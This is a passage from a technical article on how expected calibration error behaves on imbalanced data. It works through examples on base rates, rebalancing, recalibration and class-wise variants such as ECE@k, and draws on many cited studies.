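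ECE is small here because it depends on the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an alternative based on statistical tests, compares two bins. In one, the mean probability is 0.49 and the observed frequency is 0.50, an absolute gap of 0.01. In the other, the mean probability is 0.0001 and the observed frequency is 0.01, a gap of 0.0099. The second bin is slightly better by absolute gap, although its probability is too low by a factor of 100 and the first bin's is off by only 2%.

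Whether the ratio matters depends on what people do with the probabilities. Suppose an unnecessary follow-up test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case of the disease counts as a loss of 200. Testing is then worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Doctors who trust the model's prediction of 0.001 would test nobody and miss all 100 cases, for a loss of 20,000, while testing everyone would give a loss of 9,900. But if a missed case counts as a loss of 20, testing is worthwhile only above about 5%. Doctors would then test nobody whether the model gave 0.001 or the correct 0.01, so the tenfold error would do no harm.

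A low base rate also limits how much under-prediction can add to ECE. In this example, only 100 of the 10,000 patients are positive, so actual positives can exceed expected positives by at most 100 in total across the bins. Under-prediction can therefore add at most 100/10,000, or 0.01, which is the base rate. A model that gave every patient a probability of 0 would have an ECE equal to this limit.

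Over-prediction has no such limit. A model that gave all 10,000 patients a probability of 0.4 would have an ECE of 0.39. This kind of error can arise from undersampling, in which developers discard common-class cases from the training data until the classes are balanced. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured the effect of undersampling on a data set in which the common class is 70 times as frequent as the rare one. ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395, though the paper attributes the extreme size of the increase to the training set having only about 50 cases left. Even the original 0.008 is more than half the ECE of a model that gives every case a probability of 0, because the base rate is about 1.4%.

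### Few cases carry little weight

A large gap can also add little to ECE if it affects few cases. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives 99,000 of 100,000 payments a probability of 0.002, and 198 of them are fraudulent, as predicted. It flags the other 1,000 with a probability of 0.9, but only 400 of those are fraudulent. The gap in the top bin is +0.5, but the bin holds 1% of the payments, so it adds only 0.005 to ECE. The lowest bin adds nothing, so the total ECE is 0.005. But the bank's investigators look only at the flagged payments, and they find fraud in 40% of them instead of the predicted 90%.

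Zingaro, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry*, give an example from a Canadian uranium mine. Their network predicts which rock a high-pressure water jet will cut away by giving a probability to each small cube, or voxel. The jet cut away only 6.3% of the test voxels, and 90.3% of the voxels had a predicted probability below 0.1. With 20 equal-width bins, ECE was 0.020. When the researchers weighted all bins equally, the error was 0.107. Chance is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since each cavity's grid has about 262,000 voxels, although neighbouring voxels are not independent. The researchers advise treating the outputs as relative scores, not probabilities.

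Medical imaging has the same problem, because most of a scan is usually background. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) notes that a three-dimensional scan can have over 100 million voxels, and that the first and last bins often hold most of them. Alsaid, Shrestha and Abbas (2026), in *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision*, tested a network that outlines lesions in ultrasound images. ECE was 0.0201 over all pixels but 0.169 in the lesion foreground. Temperature scaling lowered the foreground ECE to 0.143 but raised the overall ECE to 0.0242. Anyone choosing between the two versions by overall ECE would have picked the one with the larger calibration error in the lesions.

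Equal-width bins add a further problem, because nearly all the cases fall in the lowest bin. Matsubara and colleagues point out that ECE then amounts to comparing the average prediction with the base rate. Suppose a model gives 5,000 patients a probability of 0.002 and another 5,000 a probability of 0.018, but 90 people in the first group have the disease and only 10 in the second. The model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, and its AUROC is about 0.30, worse than guessing. Yet both groups fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where the mean probability and the observed frequency are both 0.01, so ECE is zero.

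Two equal-mass bins would separate these groups and give the correct error of 0.016. But equal-mass bins don't make a small group count for more in ECE. In the fraud example with ten equal-mass bins, the 1,000 flagged payments share the top bin with 9,000 others. The gap in that bin is 0.05 and its weight is 0.1, so the bin still adds 0.005 to ECE.

### The claim that ECE gives rare cases too much weight

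*Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023), by Jialin Guo and colleagues, argues that ECE gives too much weight to low-confidence cases from minority classes, because these cases often fall in bins with few others and so each has a large effect on its bin's accuracy. By contrast, *Socrates Loss* (2026) says that fuller bins dominate ECE, and warns that common classes may hide miscalibration in rare ones.

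The first part of Jialin Guo and colleagues' argument, that one answer affects accuracy more in a small bin than in a large one, is correct. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, one bin holds 10 and another holds 900. If one answer changes from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 0.1 in the small bin and by only about 0.001 in the large one. But ECE multiplies each bin's gap by its weight, 0.01 or 0.9, so the bin's contribution changes by 0.001 in both cases. As long as the gap keeps its sign, every answer has the same influence on the total, 1/N, where N is the number of answers. Guo and colleagues concede that ECE gives each case equal weight overall, and object only to the calculation within a bin.

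Its remedy is a version of ECE with equal-mass bins, which it tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, altered so that some classes have far fewer pictures than others. Before recalibration, ordinary and equal-mass ECE were almost the same, at 9.23% and 9.21% on one data set and 24.8% for both on another. After recalibration, they differed by up to about 0.4 percentage points, in either direction. These results show no sign that ordinary ECE overweights low-confidence cases, but the test is weak. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy regardless of how the bins are drawn, so the two versions must agree.

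The complaint does apply to chance error. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected gap was about nine times as large in a bin of 10 answers as in a bin of 1,000. Each answer in the small bin therefore adds about nine times as much chance error to ECE, though the small bin still contributes less in total.

It applies even more to measures that ignore bin size, such as the Maximum Calibration Error or the equally weighted average in the mining study. In that average, the two lowest bins hold 90.3% of the voxels but get only a tenth of the weight if all 20 bins are occupied. A voxel outside those two bins then counts on average about 84 times as much as one inside them. This makes errors at higher probabilities visible, but it also lets a few unusual cases determine the result. In ordinary ECE, as *Socrates Loss* describes, a group's influence is proportional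 to its size, so a rare class has little influence.

### Errors that cancel between classes

The two-class example with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 showed that errors for different classes can cancel in top-label ECE. They can also cancel when one class is rare. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9.

| Answer | Number | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 900 | 855 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
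| Rare class | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0 |

Top-label ECE is zero, although fewer than half of the rare-class answers are right. The errors cancel because the common class has 45 more right answers than expected and the rare class has 45 fewer. Computing the gap for each predicted class before averaging gives 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. As the class sizes become more unequal, less underconfidence in the common class is needed to hide a large error in the rare class. With 990 common-class answers and 10 rare-class answers, underconfidence of 0.005 in the common class would offset overconfidence of 0.495 in the rare class.

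Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, explain why this matters to the person who receives the prediction. A patient whose model gives a 60% chance of a particular disease wants to know how many people with that same prediction have that disease. Top-label ECE concerns everyone who received a 60% prediction of any disease. In their example, a classifier always has a confidence of 0.6, but it is right 20% of the time when it predicts one disease and 100% of the time when it predicts another. If the two predictions are equally common, top-label ECE is zero, while the error within each predicted class is 0.4. (Gupta and Ramdas reserve the name "top-label" for the version that separates predicted classes, and call the usual one "conf-ECE".)

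They found a milder form of this in real networks on CIFAR-10. For a 50-layer ResNet, the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 had almost no gap overall, but the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, separating the predicted classes often made ECE two to three times as large. Part of that increase may be chance, because about 92% of the ResNet's answers fell in the top bin, which left few per class in the others. But even in the top bin, the gap was about 0.01 overall and about 0.05 for one class. CIFAR-10's classes are normally equally common, so cancellation doesn't require imbalance, but imbalance makes it easier for a large error in a small class to go unnoticed.

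To reveal such errors, the analyst has to group cases by predicted class. Grouping them by true class can make even a perfectly calibrated model look bad. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. For a model using only health records, average ECE was 1.42%, but it was 60.35% among patients who had the condition and 14.27% among those who did not. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that ordinary ECE conceals severe miscalibration, but every patient in the first group has the condition, so any probability below 1 counts as an error. The program that gives everyone the 2% base rate would have an error of 0.98 among the sick and 0.02 among the healthy, despite being perfectly calibrated. A high figure among the sick may therefore mean only that the model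 has trouble telling sick patients from healthy ones.

The same reservation applies to some other evidence. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) reports an ECE of 2.2% for an image network and 13.4% after averaging over classes, but it also groups examples by their true class. The ultrasound figure of 0.169 has the same weakness if the true lesion outlines define the foreground.

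### Comparing data sets and monitoring a system over time

An ECE value is hard to interpret without the base rate. The table shows positive-class ECE for two bad models at different base rates.

| Base rate | ECE if every case gets a tenth of the base rate | ECE if every case gets 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

An ECE of 0.01 would be excellent on balanced data, but at a base rate of 1% a model can get it by predicting a 0% chance of disease for every patient. Chance error can make the comparison even more misleading. In a simulation by Matsubara and colleagues, a correctly calibrated model had an ECE of 0.0138 on balanced data. A model trained at a 1% base rate and tested at 2% had an ECE of 0.0139, even though its probabilities were about half what they should have been.

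Comparing models on the same test set removes differences in base rate, but not the other problems. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on a measure related to ECE. The classifier with the best average rank simply predicted the class frequencies for every case.

The base rate can also change while a system is in use. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every week, but half of all frauds are discovered too late to enter the training data, so the model's probabilities are always half the true frequencies. If fraud falls from 2% of payments to 1%, ECE falls from 0.01 to 0.005, which looks like an improvement on a monitoring chart even though the model still underestimates the probability of fraud by a factor of two.

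A change in the base rate can also make a calibrated model miscalibrated. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sorts customers' messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. This is a prevalence shift, in which the classes' frequencies change but the mix of messages within each class stays the same.

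If the model was calibrated before the outage, complaints and other messages were equally common among those scored 0.5. After the outage, complaints make up four times their former share of all messages, and other messages make up two thirds of theirs. For every 100 of each kind that used to score 0.5, there are now 400 complaints and about 67 other messages. The true frequency of complaints at this score is therefore about 0.86, and the model under-predicts it by 0.36. At a score of 0.99, the true frequency rises only to 0.998. The overall calibration error therefore depends on how many scores lie in the middle of the range.

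In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) calibrated networks for 30 medical image tasks on balanced data, then tested them on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Ordinary temperature scaling did not prevent this, but an adjustment that used the new class frequencies kept the error close to zero. Iqbal and colleagues found smaller effects for language models. They resampled test data to simulate 50 moderate shifts and compared Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options supplied by the user, with a classifier trained for each task. Jev's top-label ECE rose significantly more than the classifier's on only one of five data sets, by 1.7 percentage points. For the commercial and open models of this type that they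 tested, the shifts mattered less than the calibration error the models already had.

Someone monitoring a system can check whether a change in ECE comes from the base rate alone by weighting the new cases so that each class has its old share. If only the class frequencies have changed, the weighted ECE will return to its old value, apart from random variation. The unweighted ECE still matters, because people are using the probabilities at the new base rate.

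## Whether ECE penalises well-ranked predictions on rare classes

Critics also make the opposite complaint, that ECE is too harsh on models that find rare cases well. They point out that many people who look for rare cases need only a ranking, like the hospital that can examine only its fifty most urgent scans. ECE depends on the values of the scores, which Lane lists as one of its drawbacks. A detector can therefore rank every fraudulent payment above every legitimate one and still have a high ECE.

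Each of these steps is correct. Whether they show a fault in ECE depends on how people use the scores and how easily developers can correct them.

### A perfect ranking with a high ECE

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, and a detector gives every positive case a probability of 0.6 and every negative case 0.3. Every positive case outranks every negative one, so AUROC is 1. The table shows the detector's positive-class ECE.

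| Score | Cases | Positives | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 9,900 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.297 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | | 0.301 |

A program that gives every case the base rate of 0.01 has an ECE of 0, far better than the detector's, but an AUROC of only 0.5. An investigator who opens the detector's top 100 cases finds all 100 positives. The constant program does not rank the cases, so the investigator would have to pick 100 at random and would find one positive on average.

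Top-label ECE is also 0.301, even though the detector classifies all 10,000 cases correctly at a threshold of 0.5. The detector is underconfident, with a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7 in answers that are always right. The constant program also does better than the detector on logarithmic loss and on the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome), so this result is not limited to ECE.

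AUROC has the opposite limitation. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, so AUROC contains no information about calibration.

Real systems can also score well on AUROC and badly on ECE. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of measuring the confidence of nine language models. One method, multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces of text in a response, had an AUROC of 79.0% on a set of mathematics problems, close to the best result, but an ECE of 50.0%. Longer responses had lower products and were more often wrong, which helped the ranking, but the products did not match how often responses were correct. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both ECE and AUROC, which were almost uncorrelated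 across models for the method they propose (−0.147 on average).

### How rebalancing and changed base rates shift the scores

Well-ranked models with inflated scores are common on rare-class tasks because developers often rebalance the training data to stop the model from reaching high accuracy by ignoring the rare class. Besides undersampling, they use random oversampling, which duplicates rare cases, and SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which creates new rare cases at points between existing ones. They also use class weights, which leave the data unchanged but make errors on rare cases count more in training. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite the original SMOTE paper.

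A model trained on equal numbers of both classes over-predicts the rare class in real use, where that class is less common. This need not affect AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of cases in each class.

When the base rate changes after training, as it did when complaints to the bank surged after its outage, the scores also stop matching the correct probabilities. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for the original data then needs a correction.

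The correction is simple if only the base rate has changed. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive equal the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by how much more common the case's features are among positives than among negatives. Rebalancing changes only the first factor, so the correction replaces the training odds with the true ones:

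corrected odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)],

where π is the true base rate and π_train is the base rate in the training data. For a model trained on 50% positives and used where 1% are positive, the correction divides the odds by 99.

| Model's score | Odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1/11 | 0.083 |
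| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.9 thus corresponds to a probability of about 8%, and a score of 0.99 to only 50%. The correction subtracts the same amount, 4.6, from the natural logarithm of every score's odds, so the order of the cases doesn't change.

### What rebalancing does to calibration and ranking

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs to obtain the log odds. They simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each, with positives making up 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. The median AUROC was never higher after rebalancing than without it.

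They measured calibration mainly by the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to every predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. A negative intercept means the model over-predicts. Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. After rebalancing, they were −0.7 or lower at a base rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The odds correction gives −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6, so the changed base rate can explain much of the error.

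The results were the same on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with and without rebalancing. The intercepts after rebalancing ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, and the odds correction gives an expected value of −1.44. At a threshold of 0.5, the models without rebalancing detected only about 30% of the malignant tumours. Rebalancing raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold to the base rate, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

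In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended these results to other models by retraining clinical models on ten data sets with more than 600,000 patients. AUROC typically fell by 0.01 or less, while the Brier score typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In one task, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. A model built from decision trees had an AUROC of 0.83 both with and without random oversampling, but oversampling worsened its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting the 4% base rate for everyone would have scored 0.038. Like the detector in the example, the oversampled model ranks patients much better than chance but gives worse probabilities than a constant prediction.

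The one clear exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports ECE itself, averaged over five data sets and two kinds of tree-based model.

| Training method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
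| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |

Here SMOTE, oversampling and class weights improved the ranking slightly and did little harm to calibration. The type of model may explain the difference from the logistic regressions. Large trees can separate the training cases almost completely, so duplicating or reweighting rare cases changes the trees' predictions less.

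The small gain in AUROC is not typical. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE improved AUROC in about half (49.7%) of the combinations of data set and model, as would be expected if it made no difference. It worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 combinations. They also tested TabPFN-3.5, a recent pretrained model for tables, and SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and worsened its Brier score.

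They also reviewed 71 empirical studies of methods for imbalanced data and found that none reported a measure of calibration. Researchers who look only at ranking or decisions can therefore miss damage to calibration. A high ECE in a well-ranked model often indicates a training step that did little to improve the ranking, so the penalty is useful in these cases.

### Recalibration can remove the penalty

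ECE is not meant to measure ranking. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) treat the correctness of decisions at a threshold, the accuracy of probabilities and the order of cases as separate questions that need different measures.

Recalibration can also correct the scores of a model that ranks cases well. A recalibrator fitted to held-out cases would map the example detector's score of 0.3, which only negatives receive, to 0, and its score of 0.6, which only positives receive, to 1. This preserves the ranking and lowers ECE from 0.301 to 0.

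*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) therefore proposes measuring miscalibration as the share of a model's total loss that recalibration can remove. By this measure, miscalibration accounts for all of the example detector's loss and none of the constant program's. ECE alone doesn't show whether a model's predictions would still be poor after recalibration.

Recalibrating with temperature scaling can't correct a changed base rate in a two-class task. At any temperature, it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, whereas the correct value in the earlier table is 0.01. The odds correction needs no held-out data, but it assumes that the model's scores were calibrated on its training data and that rebalancing changed only the base rate.

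SMOTE can violate the second assumption because it adds artificial cases. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, the odds correction slightly raised the ECE of tree-based models trained with SMOTE, from 0.090 to 0.096. On one data set, ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.082. SMOTE had barely affected calibration there, so there was little over-prediction to remove, and the correction probably made the scores too low. For the logistic regressions on ovarian tumours, SMOTE shifted the scores by almost the full predicted amount, so the correction would have worked much better.

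Other methods learn the correction from held-out cases. One of them, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve by assuming that the true log odds rise in a straight line with the score. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that Platt scaling cannot correct a model that is perfect for its undersampled training data. In the table of corrected scores, 0.5 maps to 0.01, 0.9 to 0.083 and 0.99 to 0.5. A Platt curve that fits the first two values would map 0.99 to about 0.13. The error is greatest among the highest scores, which matter most to someone looking for rare cases.

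Phelps and colleagues show that using the log odds of the score instead of the score solves this problem. They also prove that ordinary Platt scaling can work when a model pushes its scores towards the middle in a particular way. For general use, they recommend fitting a flexible smooth curve to the log odds.

Isotonic regression makes even fewer assumptions. It fits a step function that never decreases, so it cannot reverse the order of two cases. It can create ties, however, which can change AUROC slightly.

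In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. Platt scaling also lowered their AUROC from 0.867 to 0.848, which erased SMOTE's small gain over the models without rebalancing (0.850). Part of this loss came from holding back 30% of the training data for recalibration. The paper calls the effect on ranking negligible because it compares the recalibrated models with the models without rebalancing. Developers can avoid much of this problem by not rebalancing.

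Recalibration also has to be repeated or adjusted when the base rate changes again. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improve the probabilities but don't adapt to such changes.

### When people act on the probability

A poor ECE may be irrelevant to someone who checks the top 100 cases, but wrong probabilities can do harm when people use them to decide whom to treat or which payments to block. Net benefit, a measure from medical research, shows how much. If a doctor treats everyone whose probability is at least t, then

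net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)] / N.

A threshold of 0.1 means the doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

If a doctor uses the example detector with this threshold, both 0.3 and 0.6 are above 0.1, so the doctor treats all 10,000 patients, 9,900 of them unnecessarily. The net benefit is (100 − 9,900/9)/10,000, or −0.10. With the constant program, the doctor treats nobody and the net benefit is 0. Although the detector separates the patients perfectly, using its probabilities unadjusted gives a lower net benefit than ignoring it.

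At a threshold of 0.5, the doctor treats exactly the 100 positive patients, and the net benefit is 0.01, the highest possible. Any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.6 leads to the same decisions. Above 0.6, the doctor treats nobody and misses all 100. ECE is 0.301 at every threshold, so it shows that the probabilities are miscalibrated but not whether they will lead to bad decisions.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also found harm in the ovarian tumour data, where the models trained on rebalanced data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 or higher. Doctors who followed these models at those thresholds would have referred too many women for specialist surgery, and would have done better by referring none.

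### When there are too few positives to recalibrate

The argument that recalibration solves the problem is weakest for the rarest classes, because the number of held-out positives limits how accurate a recalibrator can be. With k positives, the estimated frequency of a rare event has a typical relative error of about 1/√k, which is 10% for 100 positives, 20% for 25, and 50% for 4.

A large number of cases doesn't help much if few of them are positive. The most imbalanced data set in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* has 2,417 cases but only 34 positives. The recalibration set was 30% of the cases left after removing the test set, and it contained only about eight positives.

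Having few positives affects flexible methods most because they divide the positives among several estimates. Isotonic regression gives a probability of exactly 0 to every score below that of the lowest-ranked positive in the held-out data. With only eight positives, a future positive could easily fall in that range. Shifting all the log odds by a single amount is safer because it uses every positive to estimate one number. If its assumptions hold, the odds correction is attractive when positives are very scarce, since it needs only the two base rates.

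Even a good estimate of the shift can't fix a model trained on too little data for its number of inputs. van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that adjusting the intercept restored calibration on average in all their simulations except one. In that simulation, the training set of 2,500 had about 25 positives, undersampling left about 25 negatives, and the model had 24 inputs. With so many inputs and so few cases, ordinary logistic regression can separate the training data perfectly by making its weights ever larger. This pushes its scores close to 0 or 1, where adding a constant to the log odds barely changes them. A version of the model that penalises large weights did not have this problem.

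Recalibration can also fail in less extreme cases. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), which used several machine-learning methods and found that recalibration could not always repair the damage from rebalancing. Recalibration can therefore usually fix a poor ECE in a well-ranked model, but developers need to check the result on further cases, which must also include enough positives.

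### The criticism that survives

ECE correctly penalises the detector's well-ranked predictions, because the probabilities are wrong and the error matters to anyone who acts on them. If nobody uses the probabilities themselves, AUROC or the number of positives among the top cases is a better guide.

Even so, ECE alone should not be used to choose a model for finding rare cases, because it can favour a model that cannot tell them from other cases over one that finds them all. Recalibrating both models first removes the unfair advantage, but the detector and the constant program would then both have an ECE of 0. Only a measure of how well each one tells cases apart would show which is useful.

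## Measures designed for imbalanced classes

ECE understates calibration errors on imbalanced data because gaps in small probabilities are small, small groups carry little weight, and errors for different classes can cancel. Researchers have proposed measures for each problem, but none solves all three, and most are noisier than ECE when the rare class has few cases.

### Class-wise ECE

Class-wise ECE stops errors for different classes from cancelling. For K classes, the formula is

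class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) × | gap_bk |.

When class k counts as the positive class, n_bk is the number of cases in bin b and gap_bk is the gap in that bin. Nixon and colleagues call the measure "static calibration error", and Lane also lists the name "macro subset ECE".

On imbalanced data, overconfidence can raise top-label ECE only slightly. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) proves that the ECE of a classifier that is always overconfident cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 1. If one class makes up 99% of the cases, a classifier that always predicts that class is wrong 1% of the time, so overconfidence can raise its ECE to at most 0.01.

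In the earlier example of 900 common-class and 100 rare-class answers, all with a confidence of 0.9, top-label ECE was zero. If these are the only two classes, class-wise ECE is 0.09. Positive-class ECE is the same, because with two classes an error in one probability means an equal and opposite error in the other. Class-wise ECE is therefore worth the extra work only when there are more than two classes.

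Nixon and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure affects which recalibration method looks best. They compared two versions of histogram binning, which replaces each score with the frequency observed in its bin on held-out data. One version pooled all the classes and the other treated each class separately. They evaluated both with ordinary ECE and with a variant that differs only in computing the error class by class.

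| Data set | Measure | No recalibration | Pooled binning | Binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE by class | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet | ECE by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Pooled binning reduced ordinary ECE by 71% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet, but it reduced the class-by-class error by only 30% and 19%. Binning by class reduced the class-by-class error more on both data sets, although it increased ordinary ECE on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures need some caution because its 50,000 validation pictures provide only 50 per class on average, and chance probably inflates an error computed from so few.

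Class-wise ECE checks each class's probability separately. Panchenko and colleagues point out that a model can therefore have a class-wise ECE of zero even when the combinations of probabilities across classes are wrong.

### How much each class should count

The factor 1/K gives every class the same weight. Lane describes two alternatives, both from Obadinma, Guo and Zhu's *Class-wise calibration* (2021), a case study on hate speech about COVID-19. The size-weighted form replaces 1/K with the class's share of the cases, π_k. The contraharmonic form gives more weight to the classes with the largest errors:

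size-weighted ECE = Σ_k π_k × ECE_k,

contraharmonic ECE = Σ_k ECE_k² / Σ_k ECE_k.

Suppose nine classes each make up 11% of the cases and a tenth class makes up 1%. Model A gives every class a probability of 0.1 in every case. Model B always gives the rare class a probability of 0 and each of the others one ninth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of the rare class | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ECE of each other class | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
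| Class-wise ECE | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Size-weighted ECE | 0.011 | 0.0012 |
| Contraharmonic ECE | 0.050 | 0.0056 |

For Model A, the contraharmonic form is nearly three times as large as class-wise ECE, because the rare class's large error gets half of the total weight. The size-weighted form prevents cancelling, but it again gives small groups little weight. It almost ignores the rare class's error, so it is a poor choice for anyone concerned about rare classes. A drawback of the contraharmonic form is that chance can make a class's error look larger than it is, which also increases the weight that class gets.

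All three measures are small for Model B, although it always gives the rare class zero probability. Under-predicting a class can add at most the class's base rate to its ECE, and Panchenko and colleagues prove a similar bound for models that nearly always under-predict a class. Class-wise ECE therefore still hides large relative errors in small probabilities.

Panchenko and colleagues use the factor 1/K but remark in a footnote that weights of 1/π_k would seem more natural. Dividing by the base rate makes the rare class's error 1 for Model B, because it predicts none of the class's members, and 9 for Model A, because it predicts ten times as many members as there are. These figures are much easier to interpret but noisier. Even with a single bin and a perfectly calibrated model, chance adds about 0.8/√m to the relative error of a class with m members in the test set, which is 0.08 for 100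 members and 0.4 for four.

### Many classes and near-zero probabilities

Class-wise ECE is hard to interpret when there are many classes, because the error for each class is small. The predicted probabilities for each case add up to 1, so with 1,000 classes they average 0.001, and most are far smaller. The outcomes for each case also add up to 1, so the class errors cannot total more than 2. Class-wise ECE is the average of these errors over the K classes, so it is at most 2/K. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a model that was always certain and always wrong would have a class-wise ECE of 0.002 but a top-label ECE of 1.

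The usual remedy is to leave out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, as Nixon and colleagues do with Adaptive Calibration Error. Each case's probabilities sum to 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or higher. With 1,000 classes, this threshold therefore removes at least 90% of the probabilities. Unlike top-label ECE, the thresholded measure still includes a model's second and third choices, and a second choice can have a probability of almost 0.5. According to Lane, the measure's inventors recommend it when there are more than 100 classes.

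A threshold can also remove the errors that matter for a rare class. In the earlier example, a model gave 10,000 patients a 0.001 probability of a disease that 1% of them had. With a threshold of 0.01, the measure leaves out all the predictions for the disease, and with them the tenfold under-prediction. Thresholding suits tasks with many classes, where most small probabilities are unimportant, but not screening for a rare disease, where a probability of 0.005 may justify a test.

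Guilbert, Caelen and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration Methods in Imbalanced Binary Classification*, looked for a calibration measure that reflects detection, the main purpose of such tasks. One measure Lane takes from their work, ECE@k, uses only the k cases with the highest scores. In the example of the bank that investigates 1,000 flagged payments, ECE@1,000 is 0.5, the full gap among those payments, whereas ordinary ECE is 0.005.

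ECE@k depends on the choice of k, and frauds with scores outside the top k have no effect on it. Guilbert and colleagues set the number of bins to the base-10 logarithm of k, which gives three bins for 1,000 cases. Lane warns that this can leave very few bins in small data sets. A variant averages ECE@k over evenly spaced values of k, so it depends less on a single choice.

### Raising the weight of small bins

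Guilbert and colleagues also proposed the imbalanced calibration error, which keeps all the cases but gives small bins more weight. As Lane presents it, with p_b for the share of cases in bin b, the formula is

imbalanced calibration error = Σ_b p_b^α × | gap_b | / Σ_b p_b^α.

The exponent α depends on how evenly the cases are divided among the classes:

α = −Σ_k π_k log π_k / log K.

α is the entropy of the class frequencies, scaled so that its maximum is 1. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. When the classes are equal in size, α is 1 and the calibration measure equals ECE. As one class comes to dominate, α approaches 0 and the weights of all occupied bins become nearly equal.

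Suppose 99% of cases fall in a bin with a gap of 0.01 and the other 1% in a bin with a gap of 0.5. ECE is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.015. If the rare class makes up 1% of cases, α is about 0.08. The small bin then has 41% of the weight instead of 1%, and the imbalanced calibration error is 0.21.

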